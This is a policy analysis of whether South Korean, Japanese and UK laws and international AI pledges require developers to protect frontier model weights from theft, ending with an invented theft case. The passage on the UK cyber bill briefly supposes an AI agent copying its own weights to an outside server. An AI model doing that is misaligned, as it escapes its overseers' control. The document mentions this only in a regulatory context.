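South Korea uses similar names for two schemes with different effects. In 2022 the science ministry chose AI as one of twelve "national strategic technologies", but that list mainly directs research funding and other support. A separate 2022 law on "national advanced strategic industries" does impose protective duties, and it began with fields such as chips, displays and batteries. A press report that AI has become a strategic technology in South Korea therefore doesn't mean that AI developers have to protect anything.

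#### What a designation would have to get right

The entry would protect weights most clearly if it named them. Existing entries usually describe a technology for designing or manufacturing something. A similar entry for "technology for training large AI models" would plainly protect training methods, but a developer might argue that the finished weights are a product of that technology, not part of it. The Act's definition of industrial technology supports protecting weights, since it includes technical information needed to produce or use goods and services, and nobody can run a model without its weights.

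The minister also has to keep designations to the necessary minimum and weigh them against the spread of technology. This constrains any designation of AI, because several South Korean developers, including LG and Upstage, have published the weights of some of their models. A sensible designation would therefore be limited to unpublished weights above some level of capability or computation, and it might initially cover very few models.

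The penalties fall mostly on the thief. Since July 2025, someone who takes a national core technology abroad has faced at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. Before the 2025 amendments, a holder that refused or obstructed the protective measures faced an administrative fine of at most 10 million won (about $7,000), which a developer would hardly notice. The Act also regulates exports of the technology and sales of the company to foreign buyers, and losing permission for either would hurt a developer more.

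The Act was written for technology held in South Korea. It would cover a Korean developer's weights in a Korean data centre, but not the weights of American models that Koreans use every day. The AI Basic Act has a wider scope that includes those models, at least on paper.

#### The Network Act

South Korea's Network Act regulates online services. Article 45 requires service providers to take measures to protect the security of the networks they use and the reliability of the information on them. The science ministry's guidelines under the article cover illegal leaks of information, but the ministry can only recommend that companies follow them.

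The certification requirement has more force. Large online services, including those with at least 10 billion won in revenue from such services or an average of a million daily users, must have their information security management certified. To qualify, a company has to list its information assets and control access to them. The weights that run a popular chatbot are one of those assets, and an assessor could reasonably ask who can copy them. There is therefore a fair argument that the requirement can be interpreted as a duty to secure weights. The argument is weaker for copies on a separate training cluster, because the certificate covers the service and the systems behind it.

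Companies must also report a breach within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The Act defines a breach as an attack on a network or information system, such as by hacking or malicious software. This would cover an outsider breaking in and copying weights, even if the service kept running, but probably not an engineer copying them with a valid password. Failure to report carried a fine of up to 30 million won in 2025, the same low maximum as in the AI Basic Act. In October 2025, after a series of large breaches, the government announced plans to increase penalties and to allow investigations to start without a report from the company.

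The Network Act may therefore already protect weights in live use against outsiders, which is part of what the AI Basic Act leaves in doubt. The Industrial Technology Protection Act is still the stronger candidate, because one ministerial notice would extend it to unreleased weights and to insiders.

### Japan: technology controls and economic security

Japan has several laws on sensitive technology, and the newest deal with companies in some detail. But these laws leave the security of a commercial developer's weights almost entirely to the developer.

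Article 25 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technologies to foreign countries or non-residents. Since May 2022, the economy ministry has also applied it to transfers inside Japan when the recipient is under the strong influence of a foreign government or company. Unlisted technology can also need permission if it might help someone develop weapons. A developer might therefore have to apply before giving a foreign laboratory a model with strong chemistry skills.

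If a spy copied the same model, the developer would not have provided it to anyone. The spy might break the article by sending the files abroad, but the developer would be at risk only if officials could show that the "theft" was a disguised transfer. Adding weights to the list would not change this, though it would force developers to consider which foreign employees and partners could open the files.

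Since the end of 2024, the economy ministry has also required companies to report certain transfers of manufacturing know-how in advance, so that officials can discuss the risk of leaks with them. The first list covered electronic components, materials and electron microscopes.

#### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 has a section on essential infrastructure, which is meant to stop foreign powers from sabotaging services through suppliers. It first covered 14 sectors, including electricity, finance and telecommunications, and the Diet later added ports. Ministers designate the important companies in each sector. A designated company must notify the government before it installs critical equipment or outsources its maintenance, and the government can recommend or order changes.

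Some designated companies also develop AI. NTT, for instance, runs much of Japan's telephone network and has built a family of language models called tsuzumi. The government can examine the equipment in the telephone network, but this does not let it control who can copy tsuzumi. The Act lists the sectors it covers, and AI development is not among them. A minister could not add it by designation, so the Diet would have to amend the Act. Even then, the duty would concern risky suppliers, and protecting weights would need a further rule.

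Another part of the Act sometimes requires private companies to guard their own technology, much as a weight security duty would. When someone applies for a patent on an invention that could endanger national security, the government can keep the application secret. Under Article 75, the applicant must then control who handles the information and take other prescribed measures against leaks. However, a patent application explains how an invention works and would not normally include the weight files, and a company can avoid the procedure by not applying.

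#### The 2025 cyber defence legislation

In May 2025 the Diet passed two laws on "active cyber defence". They let the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attacks, and let the police and armed forces disable servers that attackers use. They also require the infrastructure companies designated under the 2022 Act to tell the government about their important computers and to report intrusions. These requirements were due to take effect by late November 2026.

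A frontier developer that is not one of these companies has no such duty. The legislation also treats some other computers as important, including those on which businesses hold certain state secrets. Ordinary commercial weights are not state secrets, so storing them does not make a developer's computers important under the legislation. The developer might still benefit from the government's help if its attackers were also targeting a power company.

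#### Secrets that the state shares with companies

Japan's strongest candidate is a 2024 law on "important economic security information", in force since May 2025. It lets ministries classify unpublished information about essential infrastructure and supply chains if a leak could harm national security. Such information can include innovative technology. Companies that receive it must protect it under a contract with the ministry, and only people who have passed a security check may handle it. Anyone who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

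The law mainly concerns information that the government holds. But a ministry can commission research from a company and, with the company's consent, classify what the research is expected to produce. If the government paid for a model to defend the electricity grid and classified its weights, the company would have to secure them. This duty therefore requires both a contract and a classification.

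The weakness is that classification requires the developer's consent. A developer that trained a model with its own money could refuse, and the government could not then classify the weights just because the model was dangerous. Japan has no equivalent of the South Korean minister's power to designate commercial models, and would need legislation to create one.

### The United Kingdom: the cyber bill, export controls and espionage law

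The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was near the end of its passage through Parliament in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would extend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, the UK's cyber security rules for essential services and some digital services. Parts of it will need further regulations after it becomes law.

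In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister described the bill's scope as "tight" and said the government had chosen to concentrate on essential services whose failure poses an imminent threat to life. The bill does not list AI developers as such, but its rules could apply to a developer that owns a data centre, provides cloud services or supplies another organisation.

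#### Data centres

The Bill would make data centres an essential service. According to the UK government's *Data centres* paper of March 2026, the rules would apply to centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the centre only for its own computing. Large training clusters use far more than 10 megawatts, so the rules would almost certainly cover a frontier developer with its own centre in Britain, but they would not cover weights held in a data centre abroad.

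Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the network and information systems their service relies on. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could demand information, interview staff, impose fines and enter the premises, including buildings where a company keeps frontier weights.

The official would be asking about the building, though. The paper defines a data centre service as providing the structure that houses computers, together with its power, cooling and security systems. A company that rents out space must keep intruders away from the racks, but it doesn't control the software on its tenant's servers, and an employee of the tenant can copy the weights without touching the operator's systems. The paper's main example is a loss of service rather than a theft. Two data centres failed in the July 2022 heatwave, and most clinical IT at three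 hospitals went down.

A developer that runs its own data centre, by contrast, controls the servers as well as the building. The 2018 regulations define the security of a system to include the confidentiality of the data on it, and weights are data. The regulator could therefore argue that a developer that lets people copy its weights has not secured its systems. The developer would answer that its duty covers only the systems that keep the centre working, and the definition of the service favours that reading.

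The reporting rules might cover more, because data centre operators would have to report incidents that affect their systems or service and "any other incidents" that could have a significant impact in the UK. The theft of a model capable of serious cyberattacks might well have such an impact. Business Quarter reports that operators would have 24 hours to send a first notification and 72 hours to send a full report, and that the National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The rules would not require stronger security, but they could give the government early warning of a theft, which California's law does not provide until somebody is hurt.

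#### Cloud and managed services

Cloud providers already have security duties under the 2018 regulations, as Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* notes. Some frontier developers are also cloud providers. Google, for example, sells access to its Gemini models through its cloud business, and that service relies on the systems that hold the weights for those customers. The definition of security includes confidentiality, so Google may already have a legal duty in the UK to protect the copies of the weights on those systems.

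This is probably the best argument for a duty under the existing British rules, but it has limits. It applies to the copies that serve cloud customers, but not to an unreleased model on a research cluster. A company that only offers a chatbot or access to a model may not be providing "cloud computing", which the regulations describe in terms of shared computing resources. The regulator might also see protecting customers' data as a provider's main duty, and so give little attention to the provider's own files.

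The Bill would also regulate medium-sized and large managed service providers, which are companies that run other organisations' IT. If a developer's IT contractor were one of them, it would have to secure its own systems, making it harder for thieves to get in through the contractor. Hiring the contractor would not give the developer any duty.

#### AI developers as critical suppliers

The Bill would also let regulators designate "critical suppliers", which would face what the UK government calls mandatory cyber requirements. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that an AI developer could be designated if an energy company or data centre used its model. She objects because Britain depends on foreign models and more regulation might delay access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed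 or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

Her reading of the designation power is plausible. According to Mondaq's summary of the criteria, a supplier can qualify if an incident disrupting its supply would probably have a significant impact on the economy or everyday life. An AI company could meet that test if a hospital system or electricity network relied heavily on its model. However, a theft of weights would not disrupt supply, so the designation would be based on a risk other than theft.

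Britain already has a similar scheme for the financial sector, which suggests that the duties might be narrow. The Treasury has designated several technology suppliers as critical third parties. According to Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, oversight applies only to particular services that they supply to financial firms. A regulator that took the same approach to an AI developer would check whether a model it supplies to a hospital kept working, but might never examine how the developer stores its next model.

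Smith also describes a government amendment from October 2026 as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Miller, who works for the AI security company HelmGuard, gives a much narrower account in *Cyber security*, written after the Commons debate in November. He writes that the new AI clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both articles are opinion pieces, and Smith wrote before the clause had gone through its remaining stages.

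According to Miller, the clause would have little to do with ordinary weight theft, because a human thief who copies a file has not caused anyone to lose control of an AI. It might apply if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server. Even then, it would help the government find out what had happened but would not oblige the developer to prevent it. The government's stated aim fits this narrow reading. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that ministers wanted to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks. They had good reason to worry, because the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

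The Bill is nevertheless the UK's strongest candidate. After it becomes law, a regulator would have to designate the developer as a critical supplier, and ministers would have to make regulations whose security duties clearly covered model confidentiality. As introduced, the Bill also let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds, with a maximum fine for disobeying of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If that power survives, a minister could order a designated developer to secure its weights without waiting for general rules.

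#### Export controls and investment screening

British export controls cover transfers of listed software and technology, including electronic transfers, and a company that makes them without a required licence can commit a crime. The government added some quantum and semiconductor technologies to the list in 2024. Model weights were not listed in 2025, although a model built for a military purpose might fall under an existing entry, and wider controls apply to technology for weapons of mass destruction. As in Japan, a developer does not export its weights when someone steals them.

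If the UK government added weights to its export control list, it could attach security conditions to export licences. A London developer would then have to meet those conditions for any copy of its model it sent to a foreign data centre, but not for copies it kept in the UK.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the government a more direct way to protect weights, but only when someone is buying or investing in a developer. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must tell the government about certain acquisitions before completing them, and the government can approve a deal on conditions. It could issue a binding order requiring the company to keep particular people away from its weights, or to store the weights at an approved site.

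#### The National Security Act 2023

Section 2 of the National Security Act, which modernised Britain's espionage offences, makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The definition of a trade secret covers information with economic, industrial or military value that its holder could be expected to protect, so unpublished frontier weights should qualify easily. The offence fits the theft of weights by a foreign state better than the old secrecy laws did, because those focused on information useful to an enemy.

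Ministers can also declare sites to be "prohibited places", where entering or inspecting them for a purpose harmful to the UK becomes a serious offence. They might do this for a data centre that held important weights. The police would gain powers to move people away from the building, and a spy would risk a longer sentence. But the developer would not have to improve its security, since neither part of the Act requires the owner of a secret to guard it.

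### When weights contain personal data

Personal data laws in all three countries require companies to take appropriate security measures, and regulators enforce them with large fines. In August 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, which also develops language models, about 134.8 billion won after hackers stole data on some 23 million subscribers. The fine was more than 4,000 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act.

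A developer must clearly protect a training dataset full of names and addresses. The weights are harder to classify because they are numbers rather than records about people. But language models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have got models to reproduce real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. If someone can extract such details from the weights, the weights arguably contain personal data, and the security duty would apply to them.

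Regulators have not agreed on whether model weights are personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. Its opinion does not bind the UK, although UK law has similar wording. Japan's regulator takes a view more favourable to developers. It says in published answers that learned parameters are not personal information as long as they no longer correspond to a specific individual.

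Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made or promised changes after scrutiny by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. The changes concerned clearer information for the public, ways for people to exercise their rights, and assessments of safeguards. Burges Salmon does not mention any change to how the companies protect their weights.

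A regulator could create a duty to secure weights without new legislation by deciding that a model's weights contain personal data and that the developer has secured them badly. The required level of security would depend on the risk to the people whose data the weights contain. These laws would require strong protection for a harmless model that had memorised medical records, but none for a model that could plan cyberattacks if it had memorised nobody's details. A developer could also avoid the duty by removing personal details before training, which would not make a stolen copy of the model any less dangerous.

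## International pledges on weight security that the three governments support

International texts mention model weights more often than the national laws of South Korea, Japan and the UK do. The argument that states already share a norm on weight security would probably rest on three of them: the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, and the guidelines that cyber security agencies published in November 2023. Each of the three governments has supported at least two of these texts, but none of the texts binds developers.

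### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, South Korea and the UK, co-hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Two passages mention weights. In one, the companies affirm that they will "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". In the other, they promise to explain how they will keep severe risks within limits they set themselves, using measures such as "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

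The first promise is about spending, but a company can spend a lot on security and still have weights that are easy to steal. The second resembles the clause in California's SB 53, because the company describes its own controls in a published safety framework. The companies also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below their limits. A developer that set a strict limit on the risk of theft would have to pause if it could not secure the weights. But each developer chooses its own limit and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why.

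Both passages cover only unreleased weights, probably because some signatories publish theirs and so could not have promised to guard every model they made. The UK government's press release on the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes Meta promoting its open Llama 3 model and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi describing its language models as open source.

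Two of the 16 companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean, and none is Japanese. The only UK-based signatory is Google DeepMind, which the press release lists as "Google / Google DeepMind". By February 2025 the UK government had added more organisations, such as the US chipmaker NVIDIA, to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but none was a Korean, Japanese or British company.

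The commitments list the company only as "Google", which affects what the British government can expect to learn. Companies are supposed to give trusted bodies, including their home government "as appropriate", details that are too sensitive to publish. The text defines the home government as that of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, so if the organisation is Google, its home government is the US government. Google may still treat the British government as a trusted body, but the text does not clearly require it to.

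The companies made these promises, not the governments. Japan, South Korea and the UK were among the parties to a separate intergovernmental text, the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

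The G7, which includes Japan and the UK, agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* under Japan's presidency. The code is "voluntary guidance" from governments to AI developers, and a company has promised nothing unless it chooses to endorse it. South Korea is not in the G7, but it joined the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, a wider set of countries that Japan brought together in 2024 to support the process.

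Under the sixth of the code's 11 actions, developers should invest in physical security, cyber security and safeguards against insiders across the AI life cycle. These controls "may include securing model weights", along with algorithms, servers and datasets. The guiding principles that accompany the code (G7) contain the same sentence. On its own, this sentence makes weights an optional example, so a developer could follow the code by protecting its servers and datasets without considering weights separately.

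But the code is firmer than the words "may include" suggest. Under it, developers "should" require people to store and work with weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access", to reduce the risks of unsanctioned release and unauthorised access. They should also run a programme to detect insider threats that is as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

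As advice, the code is better than the Seoul commitments. It describes what developers should achieve as well as what they should invest in. It covers development as well as release, so it applies to a finished model that nobody outside the company has used. It also directly addresses the risk from employees, which RAND's experts considered significant. However, "appropriately secure" is vague, and the code does not specify which attackers the controls should stop.

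Much of this wording comes from the United States. In July 2023, seven US companies promised the White House that they would protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase repeated in the Seoul commitments. The Hiroshima code's passages on secure storage and insider threats also closely follow that pledge. According to their press release, the Seoul commitments build on both earlier texts. The similar wording is weak evidence that several governments reached the same view independently, because the drafters were partly reusing a promise that companies had already accepted.

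### The cyber agencies' guidelines

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart, CISA, led work on the third text, NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, according to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. These agencies included South Korea's National Intelligence Service, Japan's cyber security centre (then called NISC) and a science policy secretariat in Japan's Cabinet Office. It is the only one of the three texts that public bodies from all three countries endorsed directly.

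The guidelines mention weights in three places, only one of which is about theft. They first warn organisations that weights obtained from somebody else may contain malicious code. They also recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. This lets users detect tampering but doesn't reveal theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash.

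The agencies explain that an attacker can reproduce a model directly, by acquiring its weights, or indirectly, by querying it many times. They recommend "standard cyber security best practices" to protect against direct access. They also advise organisations to know where their models are, control access to them in both research and live use, and separate the systems that hold sensitive code or data. Following this advice well would make a developer's models much harder to steal, but any competent security team would already be familiar with it.

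The agencies wrote the guidelines mainly for organisations that build AI systems on hosted models or connect to a model through another company's service, rather than for frontier developers. Many of the intended readers never hold the weights of a frontier model, though the agencies urge everyone involved in AI to read the guidelines.

The guidelines are recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. The agencies agreed on what good practice looks like but did not agree to make companies follow it. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, nevertheless called the guidelines a "historic agreement that developers must invest in".

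### Who reported, and who checked

The G7 governments asked the OECD to find ways to monitor "voluntary application" of the Hiroshima code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Reporting* (2024). This led to a public questionnaire, which launched in February 2025 and is described on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. The US think tank Brookings counts 39 questions in seven sections.

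The OECD asks organisations what measures ensure that people store and work with model weights in an appropriately secure environment with limited access. It also asks how often they review their security and whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. The OECD thus treats weights as a normal subject for reporting, despite the words "may include" in the code. But these questions don't cover how many people can copy the weights or whether outside experts have tried to break in.

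As of 30 November 2026, the OECD listed 25 published reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Some organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported in both years. Many of the others do not train frontier models, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a Korean preparatory school.

| | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed the Seoul commitments | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None | Google DeepMind, as part of Google |
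| Hiroshima reports dated 2026 | Fayston Preparatory School, By My Side Labs | NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, Rakuten, Ubie, Cognisant | None |
| Agencies that endorsed the 2023 guidelines | National Intelligence Service | NISC, Cabinet Office science secretariat | NCSC |

Japanese companies have taken the Hiroshima process seriously. ABEJA and Hitachi joined the original seven later in 2025, according to a speaker in a University of Tokyo event summary (2026). South Korea's two Seoul signatories have not submitted a Hiroshima report, and no organisation is listed under the UK. Google reported in 2025, but as a US company.

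The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), used reports from 20 organisations. The OECD (2025) presented it as evidence that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. That conclusion relies on the organisations' own accounts, which the OECD does not review or verify before publishing. The OECD also states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

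It also tells organisations to leave out confidential information. This is sensible, since a public list of security controls would help a thief, but it means the reports are unlikely to contain what readers need to judge weight security. For example, a company can truthfully write that it limits access to its weights even if a thousand people can copy them. Brookings found the first reports hard to compare and recommended stronger verification.

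In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, which it says is simpler, distinguishes model developers from companies that only use models, and aims to attract smaller organisations (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. By the end of November, more than half of them, including Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank, had no report dated 2026 on the list. The changes should bring in more reports, but they do not require anyone to check the answers.

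The Seoul commitments have no questionnaire and name no body to check them. Their main result is the safety frameworks that companies promised to publish before the Paris summit in February 2025. At least twelve companies had published one by March 2025. Some frameworks discuss weight security in detail. Google DeepMind's refers to RAND's security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls meant to make its weights harder to steal, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Naver's framework focuses mainly on misuse and loss of control over AI.

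The pledges may therefore have encouraged some developers to explain their security, and perhaps to improve it. Their effect is hard to judge, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit and have valuable models to protect in any case.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute led to bad publicity, but there was no regulator to decide who was right. Poor weight security would have been harder for the parliamentarians to spot than missing test results.

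### Later summits and the OECD's guidance on due diligence

Later summits did not make the Seoul promise on weights binding. The Paris summit declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Japan and South Korea signed it, but the UK refused, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. The UK did not then adopt a binding security rule of its own.

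The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on access to AI and its benefits. Developers there voluntarily committed to sharing data about how people use AI and to testing models in more languages, neither of which protects weights. The OECD and Japan's communications ministry promoted the Hiroshima questionnaire at a side event, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page.

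The OECD's 2026 guidance on due diligence for AI applies the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of government recommendations to companies that the Hiroshima code also mentions. Due diligence here means that a company looks for harm it may cause or contribute to, tries to prevent it, and reports on what it has done. A developer could reasonably include the theft of a dangerous model among those harms.

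South Korea, Japan and the UK all support the Guidelines and must each maintain a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints about companies. A campaign group could complain that a developer had ignored the risk of weight theft. The office could offer mediation and publish a statement, which is more than anyone can obtain under the Hiroshima code. It could not fine the company or order it to move its weights to a safer server. Complainants may want to check the guidance's exact wording on security before relying on it, but even stronger wording would not create a legal duty.

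### Endorsed abroad, optional at home

South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, which name unreleased weights and insider threats, seven months before its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The government had publicly welcomed the commitments, so suitable wording was available when the Act passed. Article 32 nevertheless requires only the management of risks in general. The omission of weights may not have been deliberate, but the earlier commitments make it harder to argue that nobody had thought of them.

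Japan led work on the Hiroshima code, which recommends limiting access to weights, and then passed a law that only requires companies to cooperate with government measures. The code can still influence the guidelines issued under that law, but those guidelines are also advisory. The UK helped produce all three international texts and wrote its own code that explicitly mentions weights, but it has not made any of these binding on developers.

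The governments have given some reasons for relying on voluntary measures:

- **South Korea:** In the press release on the Seoul commitments, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, argued that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. He expected the commitments to become best practice across the industry.
- **Japan:** The Cabinet Office wanted to encourage development and use. The speaker in the University of Tokyo summary explained the Hiroshima reports in a similar way, as voluntary efforts that build trust and in turn bring companies business.
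- **United Kingdom:** In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the country would not rush to regulate AI, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand.

These reasons concern AI in general and are less convincing for weights. Sunak's point applies to a model's abilities, which can surprise even its developer. But security teams have long known how to restrict access to a valuable file, log who opens it and require two people to approve a copy. They know less about stopping attacks by the most capable states, so a law could start with the basic measures and leave the highest security levels for later.

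Lee's argument about international cooperation is stronger, since a strict South Korean rule would not protect weights held in a country without one. But countries can cooperate and still have binding rules. France, Germany and Italy endorsed the voluntary Hiroshima code as G7 members, and developers that offer the most capable models there must also comply with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

Some supporters of the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. In the same press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". The G7 governments also presented their code as guidance for companies to follow while governments developed "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. Three years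 later, Japan and the UK still have no binding rule on weight security to replace it.

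## One stolen model under the three systems

In this invented case, a developer trains a frontier model with its own money, keeps the weights secret, and offers the model through a chatbot with two million daily users. In August 2026 it puts a copy of the weights on a research server where several teams share one administrator password and nobody records who opens the files. On 1 September an outsider breaks in over the internet and copies the weights. On 1 December a criminal group uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

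To compare the laws, suppose that the developer, the server and the hospital are all in South Korea, then all in Japan, then all in the UK. In each version, no minister has designated the company or its technology for special protection. The developer sells no cloud services and rents space in someone else's data centre. Neither the weights nor the server contains personal data. The events take place during South Korea's grace period and before the British cyber bill could become law.

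### Is the model large enough for the Korean duty?

Of the three countries, only South Korea has a computing threshold, at 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the model has 400 billion active parameters and the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses to process each token, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. The usual estimate of training computation multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six:

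6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, or two operations. Training also involves calculating how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so the true total is somewhat higher.

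At this stage the model is 28% below the Korean threshold. The developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor what worked. This uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10^26. That is above the threshold if the later training counts, which it probably does, because the draft ministerial notice that BSA quotes includes fine-tuning and all other training-related computation.

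The developer might still get below the threshold, because the draft excludes computation that didn't contribute substantially to the AI's capabilities. The model exceeds the threshold by 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 30% of the later training. If slightly more than 30% of that training went into abandoned experiments, the developer could argue that Article 32 doesn't apply. The ministry would find this hard to check without the company's training records.

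Computation is only one of the three Korean conditions. The developer would have some basis for disputing the risk condition, since the government said in January that no model in the world met the standard. The rest of the case assumes that the model meets all three conditions.

### August: the badly guarded server

In South Korea, the science ministry could object if it interpreted the duty to mitigate risks as covering theft. 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 'AI 기본법' 전면 시행…'미완의 출발'*, a newspaper report from January 2026, says the government introduced the duty to prevent serious harm to society, with the possibility of advanced AI escaping control in mind. The developer could argue that this purpose excludes theft, since a thief copying a file is not an AI escaping control, but the theft could lead to the same kind of harm, and a shared password is an obvious weakness to fix beforehand.

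If the ministry took this view, it could use Article 40 of the AI Basic Act. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, that article lets the minister investigate and issue corrective or suspension orders. The developer could then change the password and start keeping records without paying a fine.

The ministry would first have to find out about the server, and it has largely given up investigations during the grace period. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and "national damage", none of which has happened in August. The Network Act's certification rules might give an assessor a reason to ask about the chatbot's weights, but the developer could reply that the research server is not part of that service.

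In Japan, the government could advise the developer to improve its security, but no authority could require the developer to do anything. In the UK, the AI Security Institute could offer similar advice if the developer told it about the server.

### September: someone has copied the weights

South Korea's Network Act imposes the clearest duty in the three countries at this stage. Because the developer runs an online service and an outsider has broken into its system, it must report the breach to the science ministry or the Korea Internet and Security Agency within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The break-in is itself a breach, so the company should not wait until it knows which files the intruder took.

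The developer might not notice the break-in for months, though, because it keeps no record of who opens the files. The 24 hours would start only when it became aware of the break-in, so it could report the break-in months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The AI Basic Act probably wouldn't require a report at this stage, even if the ministry had adopted the draft notice by then, because nobody has been hurt. But if the developer's own risk file lists theft, the ministry might argue that a risk has already materialised. BSA warns that companies may assess fewer risks if they must report every one that materialises. A developer worried about having to report could leave theft out of its file, which would give the ministry less warning that the weights were badly protected.

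The ministry could try to investigate on grounds of "national damage", since the country has lost control of one of its most capable models. But it has not publicly applied that phrase to such a theft, and the developer could argue that the possibility of a future attack does not count as damage.

Neither Japan nor the UK requires the developer to report the theft. The developer could still go to the police, and it would have good reason to ask the national cyber agency for help. If the British cyber bill had been in force and the developer had run its own large data centre, it might have had to send a first notification within 24 hours. It would not have that duty as a tenant in someone else's data centre.

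The shared password also weakens any trade secret claim the developer might bring. The thief, or a competitor that later obtained the weights, could cite it as evidence that the developer had not tried to keep the weights secret.

### December: an attack with the stolen copy

The patient's death is one of the exceptional cases in which the Korean ministry will investigate during the grace period. Officials could then order the developer to secure the server, but they would still need to interpret Article 32 as covering theft. Suspending the chatbot would put pressure on the company, but the criminals could keep using their copy.

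It is less clear whether the developer must also report an AI safety incident. There is now serious harm, but the model did not malfunction. The ministry would have to argue that failing to secure an AI is similar enough to a malfunction to count under the draft notice, and the developer would have a strong counterargument.

The developer may not even know that the attackers used its model. The hospital's investigators might find malicious software without being able to tell which AI helped to write it. BSA complains that the draft does not specify which company must report and that a developer may know nothing about an incident unless the business using its model informs it. A thief is even less likely to inform the developer. If the developer did find out and the rule applied, it would have 24 hours to submit its first report. Its final report, due 15 days after that, would have to describe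 how it had removed the remaining risk, although securing its own server would not retrieve the stolen copy.

In Japan, the case now clearly falls within the government's power under Article 16 to study improper uses of AI that have infringed people's rights. The developer's duty to cooperate might require it to answer reasonable questions about the theft, but the Act has no penalty for refusing. In the UK, the police could pursue the attackers under the Computer Misuse Act, but no regulator could punish the developer for leaving the weights exposed.

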